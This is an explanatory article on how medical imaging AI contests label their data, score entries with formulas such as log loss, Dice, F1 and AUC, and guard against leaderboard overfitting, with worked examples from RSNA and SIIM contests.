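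The organisers dropped a few scans that even the senior radiologists could not classify. These scans had no correct answer to score against, but leaving them out makes the test slightly easier than hospital work. Leaving out equivocal reports had a similar effect in the abdominal trauma contest.

They had also considered asking volunteers to draw boxes or outlines around the clots, but decided against it because it would have taken too long and they doubted that readers would agree on the boundaries. Even without outlines, the labelling took thousands of hours of radiologists' time.

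### Measuring agreement

The share of cases on which two readers agree can be misleading when most patients are healthy. In the lumbar dataset, 85.4% of the spinal canal grades are normal or mild, 8.8% moderate and 5.9% severe. Two people who assigned grades at random in these proportions would agree 74% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

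Suppose two readers look at 100 scans. Both see disease in 10 and neither sees it in 80. In five more, only the first reader sees it, and in another five, only the second does. They agree on 90 scans, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. Each reader reports disease in 15% of scans, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.15² + 0.85², or 0.745. Kappa is then 0.155 divided by 0.255, or 0.61, which is at the bottom of the "substantial" range on a commonly used scale.

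Kappa can be much higher when the question is simple. In *PENet*, a study of another model for pulmonary embolism, two radiologists reached a kappa of 0.959 on whether a clot was present. But both also had the original radiology report, which would have made them more likely to agree.

The lumbar volunteers had to reach 60% raw agreement to pass, so the strictness of the test depended on how many of the practice levels were healthy. Merging two grades can never lower raw agreement, but it can lower kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because merging also raises chance agreement. A contest can therefore report higher raw agreement after a merge even if its readers' judgements are no more reliable.

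### What wrong labels do to a score

Extra readings help more on test scans than on training scans. A network that learns from thousands of scans can average out a fair number of random mistakes, but every mistake in a test label directly affects the score. If three readers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The real gain is smaller because readers tend to struggle with the same scans.

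Even a few wrong labels can matter a great deal. Take an invented test set of 1,000 scans, 100 of which truly show disease. The readers miss 10 of these and wrongly mark 20 healthy scans as diseased, so 97% of the labels are correct. Now suppose that a perfect model gives every diseased scan a score of 1 and every healthy scan a score of 0:

| | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
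| Perfect model flags the scan | 90 | 10 |
| Perfect model leaves it unflagged | 20 | 880 |
| Total | 110 | 890 |

Its measured sensitivity is 90 in 110, or 82%, and its specificity is 880 in 890, or 99%. For a model that gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.90. Another entry could score 0.92 on this test only by reproducing some of the readers' mistakes.

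Wrong labels can also reverse the order of two good models. Suppose model A gives the true answer for 960 of the 1,000 scans and model B for 955. A is right about all 30 mislabelled scans, but each is scored as an error, so its measured accuracy is 93.0%. B makes the same mistake as the readers on 10 of the 30, perhaps because it misses the same faint signs of disease. Those 10 count as correct, along with the 935 correctly labelled scans that B gets right, so its measured accuracy is 94.5% and it ranks above A.

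If the label errors were independent of the models' own errors, this could happen only by chance. With a share e of wrong labels and a true accuracy a, the expected measured accuracy would be e + a(1 − 2e), so the better model would still score higher on average, though by a slightly smaller margin. But training labels usually come from the same kind of readers as the test labels, so models can learn the readers' habits.

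### Other ways to find the answer

Most RSNA contests have relied on specialists to read the images and label them. For the 2019 contest on intracranial haemorrhage, 60 volunteer neuroradiologists marked each head CT as normal or abnormal and sorted the bleeds into five types, AuntMinnie reported. They had more than 25,000 exams to label, which is over 400 per person even if each exam was read only once. The embolism and aneurysm labels also came from image readers. For the 2023 trauma contest, the hospitals first supplied labels based on their reports, and then 43 attending radiologists and two fellows independently graded the injuries, according to Rudie and colleagues.

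The volunteers who labelled the haemorrhage scans did not know the patient's age, symptoms or medical history and had no earlier scans, as *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* points out. Colak and colleagues list the same limitation for the embolism dataset. A radiologist in a hospital would normally have all of this information and would sometimes reach a different conclusion. The models also worked mainly from the images, so comparing their results with the panel's labels is fair in that respect. But a contest of this type can't show that a model detects more than the panel does, because any finding it flags that the panel overlooked counts as a false alarm.

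Labels from outside the image avoid this problem. In the 2023 mammography contest, pathologists had confirmed the cancers by examining tissue, and a breast counted as cancer-free if follow-up found no cancer. A model could therefore get credit for a tumour that the radiologist had missed, if someone found it later.

Pathology labels also miss some cancers, because doctors take a tissue sample only when something looks or feels suspicious. If nobody has found a slow-growing cancer by the end of follow-up, the case is labelled healthy. A cancer that appears a year after the scan may have been invisible at the time, in which case no model could have detected it. Because of these two problems, even a perfect reader of mammograms would not get a perfect score.

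The radiographs in SIIM's 2019 pneumothorax contest already had labels that software had extracted from written reports, but these labels are unreliable. For *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, two emergency physicians had to pick out the genuine cases by eye from 5,302 images labelled as pneumothorax, because some showed none. SIIM (2019) announced that radiologists from SIIM and the Society of Thoracic Radiology had made new annotations for the contest.

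The annotation team also had AI models propose annotations for radiologists to review, which appeared to speed up the work. The models had fairly high sensitivity, but this came with more false alarms. That trade-off suits a draft, because a reviewer can delete a false mark more easily than notice a missing one. A tired reviewer might still accept an outline that he or she would have drawn differently. Entries built on similar networks would then match the labels slightly better than they should.

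### Reports against experts in the knee contest

In the 2026 knee contest, two musculoskeletal radiologists and an adjudicator labelled only 58 of the 4,407 training exams. For the rest, teams received the written radiology reports and had to work out the labels themselves.

Radiologists write reports for the doctor who ordered the scan, so they tend to leave out details that don't matter for that doctor's question. Kooklan, who entered the contest, found that the reports mention the medial meniscus, a pad of cartilage on the inner side of the knee, in 94% of exams. They mention a Baker's cyst, a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee, as present or absent in only 51%, and synovitis, an inflammation of the joint lining, in 14%.

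Kooklan then compared two public sets of labels with the experts' answers on the 58 exams. For one set, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 had read all the reports and given each finding a probability. The other set came from an image model that had learned from those report-derived labels, with each exam scored by a version of the model that had not trained on it. Averaged over the twelve findings, the AUC against the experts was 0.892 for the report-derived labels and 0.896 for the image model. The figures for individual findings differ much more:

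| Finding | Present, per experts | Of these, not reported as present | Reported as present, but absent per experts | AUC, reports | AUC, image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament tear | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Medial collateral ligament tear | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.846 |
| Medial meniscus tear | 26 | 2 | 5 | 0.955 | 0.934 |
| Lateral meniscus tear | 23 | 4 | 5 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
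| Osteoarthritis, medial | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0.905 | 0.947 |
| Osteoarthritis, lateral | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0.847 | 0.857 |
| Osteoarthritis, behind the kneecap | 21 | 11 | 0 | 0.945 | 0.809 |
| Effusion (excess joint fluid) | 35 | 17 | 2 | 0.820 | 0.957 |
| Synovitis | 27 | 16 | 3 | 0.783 | 0.840 |
| Baker's cyst | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.831 | 0.913 |
| Contusion (bone bruise) | 19 | 2 | 15 | 0.865 | 0.947 |
| Fracture | 18 | 5 | 5 | 0.890 | 0.932 |

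Across all findings, the experts saw 240 abnormalities, and the reports did not state 74 of them (31%). The reports did very well on torn ligaments, which are often the reason for the scan. When they missed synovitis, they mostly did not mention it at all. For 13 of the 17 missed effusions, however, the radiologist had written that there was none. The reporting radiologists and the experts probably used different thresholds for excess fluid, which a better language model would not fix.

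Contusions show the opposite pattern, with 15 reported cases that the experts did not label. Kooklan suspects, without having checked the texts, that the language model labelled descriptions of fluid in the bone marrow as contusions. For osteoarthritis behind the kneecap, the AUC is high even though 11 of the 21 cases were missing from the reports. This is because the reports contained no false positives, and the language model gave most of the missed cases a somewhat higher probability than the healthy knees.

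The image model was trained on these flawed labels, yet it came closer to the experts than the labels did on effusion, contusions and cysts. This fits the idea that a network can average out many mistakes in its training data, and it partly justifies training on cheap labels. An equal mixture of the two sets did better than either, with an AUC of 0.927. However, a model that Kooklan trained on the mixture did no better on the hidden test than one trained on the report-derived labels alone.

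Kooklan also tried an adjustment that shows why reports make a poor test. Hospitals use different scanners, so the scanner named in an image file is a rough clue to where the scan was made. Using half of the exams, Kooklan calculated how often the reports from each group of scanners stated each finding, and added a little of that rate to the models' scores for the other half. The AUC measured against the reports rose by 0.003. Measured against the experts, it changed by between −0.003 and +0.002, depending on the model and how the scanners were grouped. The adjustment seems to have captured what radiologists at each hospital tend to write, and a team that checked only against reports would have kept it.

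A real gain of 0.003 against the experts' labels could have gone unnoticed, because 58 exams are too few to detect a change that small. Kooklan cites a larger effect found by the contest's fifth-placed team. When the team's training and checking exams came from the same hospitals, its AUC was 0.019 higher against report-derived labels but no higher on the 58 expert-labelled exams.

The small number of expert labels makes nearly every result in this comparison imprecise. Only nine of the 58 knees have a torn medial collateral ligament, so each torn knee's ranking determines a ninth of that finding's AUC. For an AUC near 0.85, Kooklan puts the standard error for a single finding at 0.04 to 0.08, a 95% margin of roughly ±0.08 to ±0.16. The gap on effusion, which has 35 cases, is fairly convincing, but the smaller gap on synovitis could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the difference between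 the overall averages runs from 0.026 in favour of the reports to 0.033 in favour of the image model, so the data support no stronger claim than that the two are about equal.

Repeated use of the same 58 exams weakens the evidence further. Kooklan tested many variants on them and calls all the results exploratory. Eight of the ten highest-ranked teams published their methods, and all eight had used these exams to compare versions of their labels. Kooklan also could not establish whether the experts had seen the reports before labelling. If they had, the reports would look more accurate than they are.

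RSNA released only the final expert labels, so outsiders can't tell how often the two radiologists disagreed. Ordinary disagreement between radiologists may explain some of the gap between the reports and the expert labels. Kooklan suggests that future contests release each expert's labels separately and withhold a second expert-labelled set until the end. Releasing the separate labels would take little extra work, since the organisers already collect them.

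## The scoring formulas and what they reward

The organisers use a formula to turn an entry's thousands of answers into one number. Teams adjust their models to improve that number, and some of these adjustments do not make the models better at reading scans. RSNA and SIIM have mainly used six formulas, and the answer that scores best on a doubtful case depends on which one is used.

### Ages, boxes and outlines

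The 2017 bone age contest used mean absolute error (MAE), which its organisers called mean absolute distance. For n children with predicted ages p and reference ages r, both in months:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|

An error of 24 months on one child adds as much to the average as errors of 2 months on twelve children, so a low average can include a few serious mistakes. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates the same. A model that is always two months too high gets the same score as one that is two months off in either direction, although subtracting two months from each estimate would correct all of the first model's errors.

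When the reference age is uncertain, the best answer is the probability-weighted median of the plausible ages. If a radiograph has a 60% chance of a reference age of 100 months and a 40% chance of 120, answering 100 gives an expected error of 8 months, while answering 110 gives 10.

In the 2018 pneumonia contest, entries drew boxes around suspicious areas of the lungs. The formula compared each box with a reference box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A box was correct if its IoU passed a threshold, and the organisers used eight thresholds, from 0.40 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. At each threshold they calculated:

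precision = correct boxes / (correct boxes + false boxes + missed reference boxes)

An image's score was the average over the eight thresholds, and an entry's score was the average over the images. Computer vision researchers usually use "average precision" to mean a different measure, the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity.

If a reference box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels to one side, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This passes six of the eight thresholds, and the image scores 0.75. If the predicted box were also 20 pixels too low, the IoU would be 0.47 and the image would score 0.25. Adding a false box elsewhere in the image would halve either score.

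Pneumonia rarely has a sharp edge on a radiograph, so those 20 pixels depend largely on how generously the labelling radiologists drew their boxes. Teams raised their scores by imitating the way the radiologists drew boxes and by deleting doubtful ones, since any box on a healthy radiograph added a zero to the average.

SIIM's 2019 pneumothorax contest asked for an outline of the trapped air, pixel by pixel. If A is the set of pixels that an entry marks and B is the set in the reference label:

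Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Dice is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. The same small error lowers it more for a small area than for a large one. Moving the outline of a square sideways by one pixel gives a Dice of 0.99 if the square is 100 pixels wide, 0.90 if it is 10 pixels wide and 0.67 if it is 3 pixels wide. But when a small area is in the same image as a large one, it hardly affects the score. If an image has one pocket of air of 10,000 pixels and another of 100, an entry that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second still scores 0.995.

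The contest averaged Dice over all images. A radiograph without a pneumothorax scored 1 if the entry left it blank and 0 if the entry marked even one pixel. Suppose the chance of a pneumothorax is q, and an outline would reach an average Dice of d if there is one. Drawing the outline then scores q × d on average, and leaving the image blank scores 1 − q, so drawing is better only if q is above 1/(1 + d). That cut-off is 56% for a large pneumothorax with a d of 0.8, and 67% for a small one with a d of 0.5. A doctor would want to hear about a possible pneumothorax at a much lower probability.

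### Log loss and its weights

RSNA has used log loss in five contests, more than any other formula. Entries give a probability p that a finding is present. The penalty is −ln(p) if the finding is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

Under log loss, the penalty for a diseased case is 0.105 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01, about 44 times as much. One confident mistake can therefore outweigh many good answers. On ten diseased scans, a model that gives nine of them 0.9 and the last one 0.01 has an average penalty of 0.56. A model that gives all ten 0.6 has an average of 0.51, which is the better score.

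If 30% of the scans that look a certain way are diseased, a model gets the lowest expected log loss on them by predicting a probability of 0.3. Log loss therefore rewards calibration, meaning that among the scans to which a model gives 0.3, about 30% have the disease. Calibration helps a doctor judge how much to trust a warning.

Most of these contests also used weights, which partly undo that advantage. In the 2024 lumbar spine contest, a normal or mild level had a weight of 1, a moderate one 2 and a severe one 4. Consider a level with true chances of 80%, 15% and 5%. To minimise the expected cost, a team has to multiply each chance by its weight and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

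| Grade | True chance | Weight | Product | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or mild | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 62% |
| Moderate | 15% | 2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Severe | 5% | 4 | 0.20 | 15% |

The best entry therefore predicts a probability of severe narrowing three times the true one. The organisers had a good reason for the weights, because overlooking severe narrowing is worse than overlooking a mild case. But a hospital that wants real probabilities from a winning model would have to reverse this inflation and then correct for the enriched dataset.

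The final lumbar score was the average of four log losses. Three covered the canal, the foramina and the subarticular recesses, one each. The fourth compared the highest predicted probability of severe canal narrowing at any spinal level with whether the patient had severe canal narrowing at any level, so half of the score depended on the canal.

The 2023 trauma contest used the same weights of 1, 2 and 4 for healthy organs, low-grade injuries and high-grade injuries. Bowel injuries had a weight of 2 and active bleeding a weight of 6. When the true chance of active bleeding was 5%, a prediction of 24% gave the best expected score. In the 2019 haemorrhage contest, the label for any bleed counted twice as much as the label for each of the five types. The 2020 embolism contest gave its largest weight, nearly a quarter of the total for the whole-exam questions, to an enlarged right side of the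 heart. This enlargement is a sign that the clot is straining the heart, so the weight reflects how sick the patient is.

Log loss is hard to interpret on its own. An entry that gave each of the three lumbar grades a probability of one-third would have a log loss of ln(3), or 1.10, at every location. CLIST's *RSNA 2024 Lumbar Spine Degenerative Classification* (2024), a copy of part of the contest standings, lists scores of 0.39 for second place, 0.49 for 60th and 1.04 for 1,641st. An entry would score 0.39 if it gave every correct answer a probability of 0.68. This conversion is only rough because of the weights, and it doesn't show how many severe cases the second-place entry found.

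Log loss also depends on how common a finding is. If 6% of scans show it, a model that answers 0.06 for every scan has an average log loss of 0.23. If half of the scans show it, a model that always answers 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69. A lower log loss in one contest than in another may therefore only mean that the finding was rarer.

### Probabilistic F1

In the 2023 mammography contest, cancers made up about 2% of the data, according to a tutorial on the contest by NHIC, a body under Rwanda's health ministry. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because an entry that called every breast healthy would have been right about 98% of the time.

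The ordinary F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

It needs a yes or no for each case. The contest used a probabilistic version that accepts any number from 0 to 1 and counts a probability of 0.4 as four-tenths of a flag. If S is the sum of the probabilities given to the cancers, T is the sum given to all cases and c is the number of cancers, then PPV becomes S/T, sensitivity becomes S/c and the formula simplifies to:

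pF1 = 2S / (T + c)

Suppose a model scores 100 examinations, 2 of which show cancer, and gives 0.4 to each cancer and 0.02 to each of the other 98. The outputs for the cancers sum to 0.8 (S) and all the outputs sum to 2.76 (T), so pF1 is 1.6/4.76, or about 0.34, even though the model separates the cancers from the rest perfectly and has an AUC of 1. If the team replaces every output above 0.2 with 1 and every other output with 0, pF1 rises to 1, although the model itself has not changed.

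Hard decisions, where every probability is 0 or 1, do better because of how the score is calculated. Suppose a case has a chance q of being cancer. Raising its predicted probability by a small amount adds, on average, 2q times that amount to the numerator and the amount itself to the denominator. This raises the score only if 2q is larger than the current score. If a small increase helps, 1 is the best prediction, and otherwise 0 is. Under log loss, hard decisions would be very risky, because a single cancer given a probability of 0 would ruin the score.

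F1 also depends on how common the disease is. The invented model from the first section, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has an F1 of 0.77 when 10% of scans show disease and 0.41 when 2% do. A cut-off that worked well on one dataset may therefore not be the best on another.

### Weighted and plain averages of AUC

RSNA's two latest contests used AUC, the chance that a diseased case scores above a disease-free one. Entries to the 2025 aneurysm contest gave 14 probabilities for each series, one for presence and one for each location. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intracranial Aneurysm Classification and Segmentation via Tri-Axial ROI and Multi-Task Learning*, describe the entry that came second and give the exact formula. Presence had a weight of 13 and each location a weight of 1, which is the same as:

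score = ½ × (AUC for presence + mean of the 13 location AUCs)

Each location therefore makes up only 1/26 of the score. If a model's AUC at one location dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing, its score would fall by 0.015. An improvement of 0.03 in the AUC for presence would make up for this. A hospital might not accept a model that can't detect aneurysms in one artery, even though this failure would barely lower the model's score.

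A model can also get much of the location score by detecting aneurysms without locating them. Take an invented set of 100 series, 40 of which show one aneurysm each, with 3 of these in a given artery. Suppose a model detects aneurysms perfectly but cannot locate them, so it gives all 13 locations the same probability. For that artery, the 3 positive series score above the 60 healthy ones and tie with the 37 that have an aneurysm elsewhere. The AUC is (60 + 18.5)/97, or 0.81. If the other locations are similar, the model's total is about 0.90, which is higher than the 0.867 that Shi and colleagues reached on the private test set, though no real entry detected aneurysms perfectly.

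The 2026 knee contest scored entries by the unweighted mean of 12 AUCs. One of Kooklan's models had a mean of 0.876 against the expert labels, with an AUC of 0.975 for excess joint fluid but 0.779 for tears of the lateral meniscus. The two findings counted equally, even though surgeons sometimes operate on a torn meniscus and excess fluid is usually a sign of some other problem.

AUC also doesn't measure how a model performs at a particular threshold, so nearly equal AUCs can go with quite different sensitivity and specificity. The same model had AUCs of 0.869 for anterior cruciate ligament tears and 0.868 for medial collateral ligament tears. Kooklan set a threshold for each ligament so that the model flagged as many knees as the experts had. The model caught 79% of the anterior cruciate tears at a specificity of 85%, but only 56% of the medial collateral tears at a specificity of 92%. These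 figures are rough because there were only 24 anterior cruciate and 9 medial collateral tears.

Because only the order of the scores matters, teams can submit numbers that are not probabilities. Kooklan converted each model's scores to percentile ranks before combining them. A knee with a rank of 0.9 for fracture scored higher than 90% of the other knees, but its chance of a fracture might be 90% or 20%. The rank also depends on which other knees are in the test set, so a clinic that scans one patient at a time would need a fixed group of earlier scans for comparison to use this method.

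### Starting from the clinical purpose

Researchers have often chosen formulas out of habit. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, report that more than half of biomedical image analysis contests from 2018 to 2022 gave no reason for their choice of measure, and a quarter cited the measure's common use. Three contests based their final ranking on two measures that were the same quantity under different names. Dice, for example, is F1 calculated on pixels.

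*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) sets out a procedure for choosing measures more carefully. An international group of more than 70 experts developed it over several rounds of consultation. The user first decides whether the problem is classifying a whole image, detecting objects, outlining a type of tissue, or outlining each object separately. The user then fills in a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of everything that should affect the choice. This includes what matters clinically (such as a tumour's edge, its volume or just its centre), how small the targets are, how rare the disease is and whether finding nothing can be the correct answer. A decision tree leads from the fingerprint to suitable measures, and further advice covers how to apply them, for instance when some patients have more images than others.

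By this procedure, F1 was only partly suited to the mammography contest. RSNA (2023) wanted models that could help radiologists with screening, where few women have cancer and someone has to decide whom to call back. F1 suits a rare disease better than accuracy does, and it pushes teams towards that yes-or-no decision. But it penalises false alarms too heavily relative to missed cancers. At a score of 0.5, flagging a further group of breasts raises the score only if more than a quarter of them have cancer. Screening programmes typically call back more than four women for each cancer they find, and in the United States many more, because they consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary second examination. The contest could instead have measured sensitivity at a false-alarm rate that a screening programme can accept. The organisers later re-scored the entries in clinical terms of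 this kind.

A formula of that type would also have depended less on the share of cancers in the dataset. Reinke and colleagues recommend measures that do not depend on this share for comparisons between datasets. F1 does depend on it, while sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not, as long as the mix of easy and difficult cases stays the same.

AUC was therefore a sensible choice for the aneurysm contest. RSNA (2025) wanted to find aneurysms before they rupture, so giving half of the weight to presence also makes sense. The location questions fit less well, because locating an aneurysm is an object detection problem and the contest treated it as a set of yes-or-no questions about arteries. A model could name the right artery because of something else in the image, and a second aneurysm in the same artery made no difference to the score. Maier-Hein and colleagues list using a measure meant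 for a different type of problem as one of three main sources of error. The organisers had marked the centre of each aneurysm, so they could have asked for a point and checked its distance from the mark.

Another of the three sources is how a measure is applied. Some patients in the aneurysm data had several series, and the formula treated each series as a separate case. A patient with three series therefore had three times the influence of a patient with one. Averaging within each patient first would have avoided this.

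### Why contests still use one number

*Metrics Reloaded* recommends using several measures together, which is its main advice that most contests do not follow. An overlap measure such as Dice reveals little about the shape of an outline, for example, and a measure of the distance between edges can miss a hole in the middle. The 2021 brain tumour contest used both for its outlining task, but most RSNA contests have ranked entries by one formula.

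The reasons for using a single formula are mostly practical. Organisers need a single ranking to award prizes, and announcing the formula in advance stops them from waiting for the results and then choosing a measure that favours a particular team. A formula also lets people without medical training take part, because a programmer who knows nothing about the spleen can tell from the score whether a change to the model helped. Errol Colak, who has helped to organise several of the contests, told RSNA that they give data scientists "a well-defined, clinically meaningful issue to tackle".

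Averaging several measures into one score hides which of them an entry did badly on. A 2026 aneurysm contest on Grand Challenge, for example, ranks entries in its outlining task by the average of six measures, including precision, overlap and the distance between edges. The contest's page gives two precision scores for comparison, 0.03 for random answers and 0.48 for a mixture of half perfect and half random answers.

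In a 2025 contest on breast MRI, the scoring program initially did not follow the stated formula, which was the mean of AUC, sensitivity and specificity. An entrant noticed that a test run with values of 0.50, 0.08 and 0.125 scored 0.50 on the leaderboard, although their mean is 0.235 (bhamm, 2025, *How is the score being evaluated?*). An organiser confirmed that the score should be the mean and corrected the program.

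Organisers could keep one formula for awarding prizes and publish the other measures too. This would take little extra work, because they already hold the reference labels and the entries' predictions. For the aneurysm contest, a table of each winning team's 13 location AUCs would show whether any team did poorly on a particular artery.

### Scoring speed as well as accuracy

Running time did not affect the main ranking of the 2026 knee contest as long as a program finished within nine hours, so a team could add models to its entry to raise its score by a few thousandths. The limit did stop some teams. Kooklan combined two large sets of models that other entrants had made public, and the program ran out of time. In a trial run, preparing the image files alone had taken about 40 seconds per exam.

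The new Efficiency Prize counted running time as well as accuracy. RSNA lists Team Kangaroo (also first in the main ranking), Claudio Verdú Ruiz and RedBull as the winners. Reinke and colleagues also encourage researchers to measure running time alongside accuracy.

Any prize for both speed and accuracy has to set how much each one counts. *The Tracking Machine Learning challenge (2021)* describes one such contest in particle physics, in which programs reconstructed the paths of particles. An entry scored nothing if it took more than 600 seconds per collision event or had an accuracy below 50%. The two best entries both had an accuracy of 94.4%. One took 0.56 seconds per event and scored 1.17, while the other took 1.11 seconds and scored 1.11, so halving the time added only 0.06 to the score. If speed had counted for much more, a fast but inaccurate program could have won.

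Speed also includes the time taken to read the image files, and reading them faster helps a hospital just as much as using a smaller neural network. The benefit depends on the disease. A knee scan can usually wait another 40 seconds, so faster processing mainly allows cheaper hardware. For a bleed in the brain, a quick answer can change which patient a radiologist looks at first.

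## Leaderboards, hidden test sets and repeated submissions

Teams in a Kaggle contest can submit new entries every day until the deadline. Before Kaggle ranks the teams by private score, each team chooses the submissions that will count, usually two.

The public score helps a team improve its model. The team also learns a little about the hidden labels from each score, and teams can make hundreds of submissions.

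### From prediction files to code

Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for Kaggle entrants, explains that when teams ran their models on their own computers and uploaded predictions, Kaggle used to release the public and private test images together without marking which were which. In a code contest, a team instead submits a notebook, a program that runs on Kaggle's computers. The team sees only a few example scans, and Kaggle swaps in the real test set when it runs the program.

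Medical contests in general have also moved from prediction files to code. Reinke and colleagues found that organizers asked for prediction files in more than 70% of tasks each year up to 2021, and for code in 75% of tasks in 2023.

Running code on unseen scans prevents teams from labelling the test images by hand. DrivenData, another contest platform, expects to catch hand labelling when it reviews the code, but prefers to make it impossible. Running code on unseen scans also prevents several other kinds of data leakage. If the images come from a public collection, as in SIIM's pneumothorax contest, a team with access to them could in principle find the same images there and look up their labels. A team could also let its model label the test images and then train on those guesses, which adapts the model to those scans.

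File metadata can also reveal answers. Kitamura and colleagues cite timestamps that show the order of events and identifiers that happen to correlate with the diagnosis. Kaggle therefore checks the file headers again after the organisers have cleaned them. In the 2026 knee contest, the headers had no age, date or institution, but still included the scanner's manufacturer and model. A program could use this information while scoring the hidden scans, and also compare the scans with one another.

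Before code contests were common, some contests, including the one on pneumonia, had a second stage. This stage began with the release of a new test set, according to a copy of Kaggle's documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Teams still received the new images, but they had less time to study them.

Under these rules, a team can still learn about the labels from its scores, and some of this learning is legitimate. In the pneumonia contest, the organisers used only the area where several radiologists' boxes overlapped as the reference box for a test image. These reference boxes were consistently smaller than the training boxes, each drawn by a single radiologist. Kitamura and colleagues report that teams had to notice and correct for this difference to get the highest scores. A team could have found the difference by shrinking its boxes and watching its public score rise.

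### How choosing by the public score misleads

A team that keeps every change that raises its public score also keeps changes that helped only by luck. This is called adaptive overfitting, because the team repeatedly uses the scores to adapt its model to one test set.

Take an invented contest with 700 public and 1,500 private test scans, roughly the sizes in the aneurysm contest, scored by the share of correct answers. A team submits many versions of a model, and in the long run each version would be right on 85% of such scans. With only 700 scans, the public scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 700), or 1.35 percentage points. The team then picks the version with the highest public score:

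| Versions submitted | Best public score, if errors are independent | Best public score, if scores correlate at 0.9 | Expected private score of the chosen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 87.1% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 86.4% | 85.0% |

The third column is more realistic, because versions of one model share most of their mistakes. A team with 100 versions would still see a false improvement of about one point. A limit of five submissions a day, as in the pneumonia contest, allows about 450 in three months.

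The private test set keeps this false improvement out of the final score, but the team may still have chosen the wrong version or spent weeks on changes that did nothing. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. A plot of its results had a sharp peak on the public data and none on the private data.

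Teams have to choose their final submissions before the private scores appear because selecting by private score could inflate results in the same way. If the organisers of the invented contest automatically counted each team's best private score, a team with 100 independent versions of a model with a true score of 85% would get about 87.3%. After learning that DrivenData would select the best submission itself, a user argued in the forum thread *Will there be a hidden private test set* that more submissions would mean a better chance of winning. The reply cited a limit of three submissions a day, which reduces the problem without removing it.

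Entrants can also design submissions purely to extract information about the hidden labels. This can badly inflate the public score after far fewer submissions than ordinary trial and error would take. Kaggle defends against it mainly by limiting submissions and rounding scores.

### A leaderboard that reports only clear gains

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that gives teams less feedback. It stores each team's best error rate so far. If a new submission beats this rate by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old rate again.

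With a step of 0.01 and a best error rate of 0.15, the leaderboard would still show 0.15 after a submission with an error rate of 0.147, but would show 0.14 after one with 0.138. The team can't tell from an unchanged score whether its submission was slightly better or much worse than its previous best, so it can't tune its model to small fluctuations in the score. It can also see only a limited number of improvements, because each has to be at least about one step.

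The right step size is hard to guess in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version in which a submission has to beat the previous best by more than one standard error, calculated from the scans on which the two differ. Suppose a new model corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes on 700 scans and makes 10 new ones. Its net gain of 10 scans is larger than the standard error of about √30, or 5.5 scans, so the leaderboard shows the new score. If it corrects 20 mistakes and makes 16 new ones, the net gain of 4 is smaller than the standard error of 6, and the old score stays.

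With k submissions and n test examples, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n) if an entrant deliberately exploits the scores. The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to ∛(log(kn)/n). Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by less than 1.5.

Blum and Hardt also ran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through the Ladder. Its rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten. The ordinary leaderboard had worked well in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

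The Ladder is less convincing for medical contests, which have small test sets. With 700 scans and 100 submissions, the cube root in its error bound is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the guarantee is nearly useless. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder lets entrants overfit severely to the leaderboard when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) argues that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Halving the permitted error also takes about eight times as many examples.

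The Ladder would also hide real progress. The top ten teams in the knee contest finished within 0.003 of each other, and the Ladder would not have shown most improvements of that size. Kooklan received a new score even for submissions that did worse than earlier ones, which shows that Kaggle did not use the Ladder in that contest.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Teams saw only their public scores during the contests, so widespread adaptive overfitting would make public scores systematically better than private ones.

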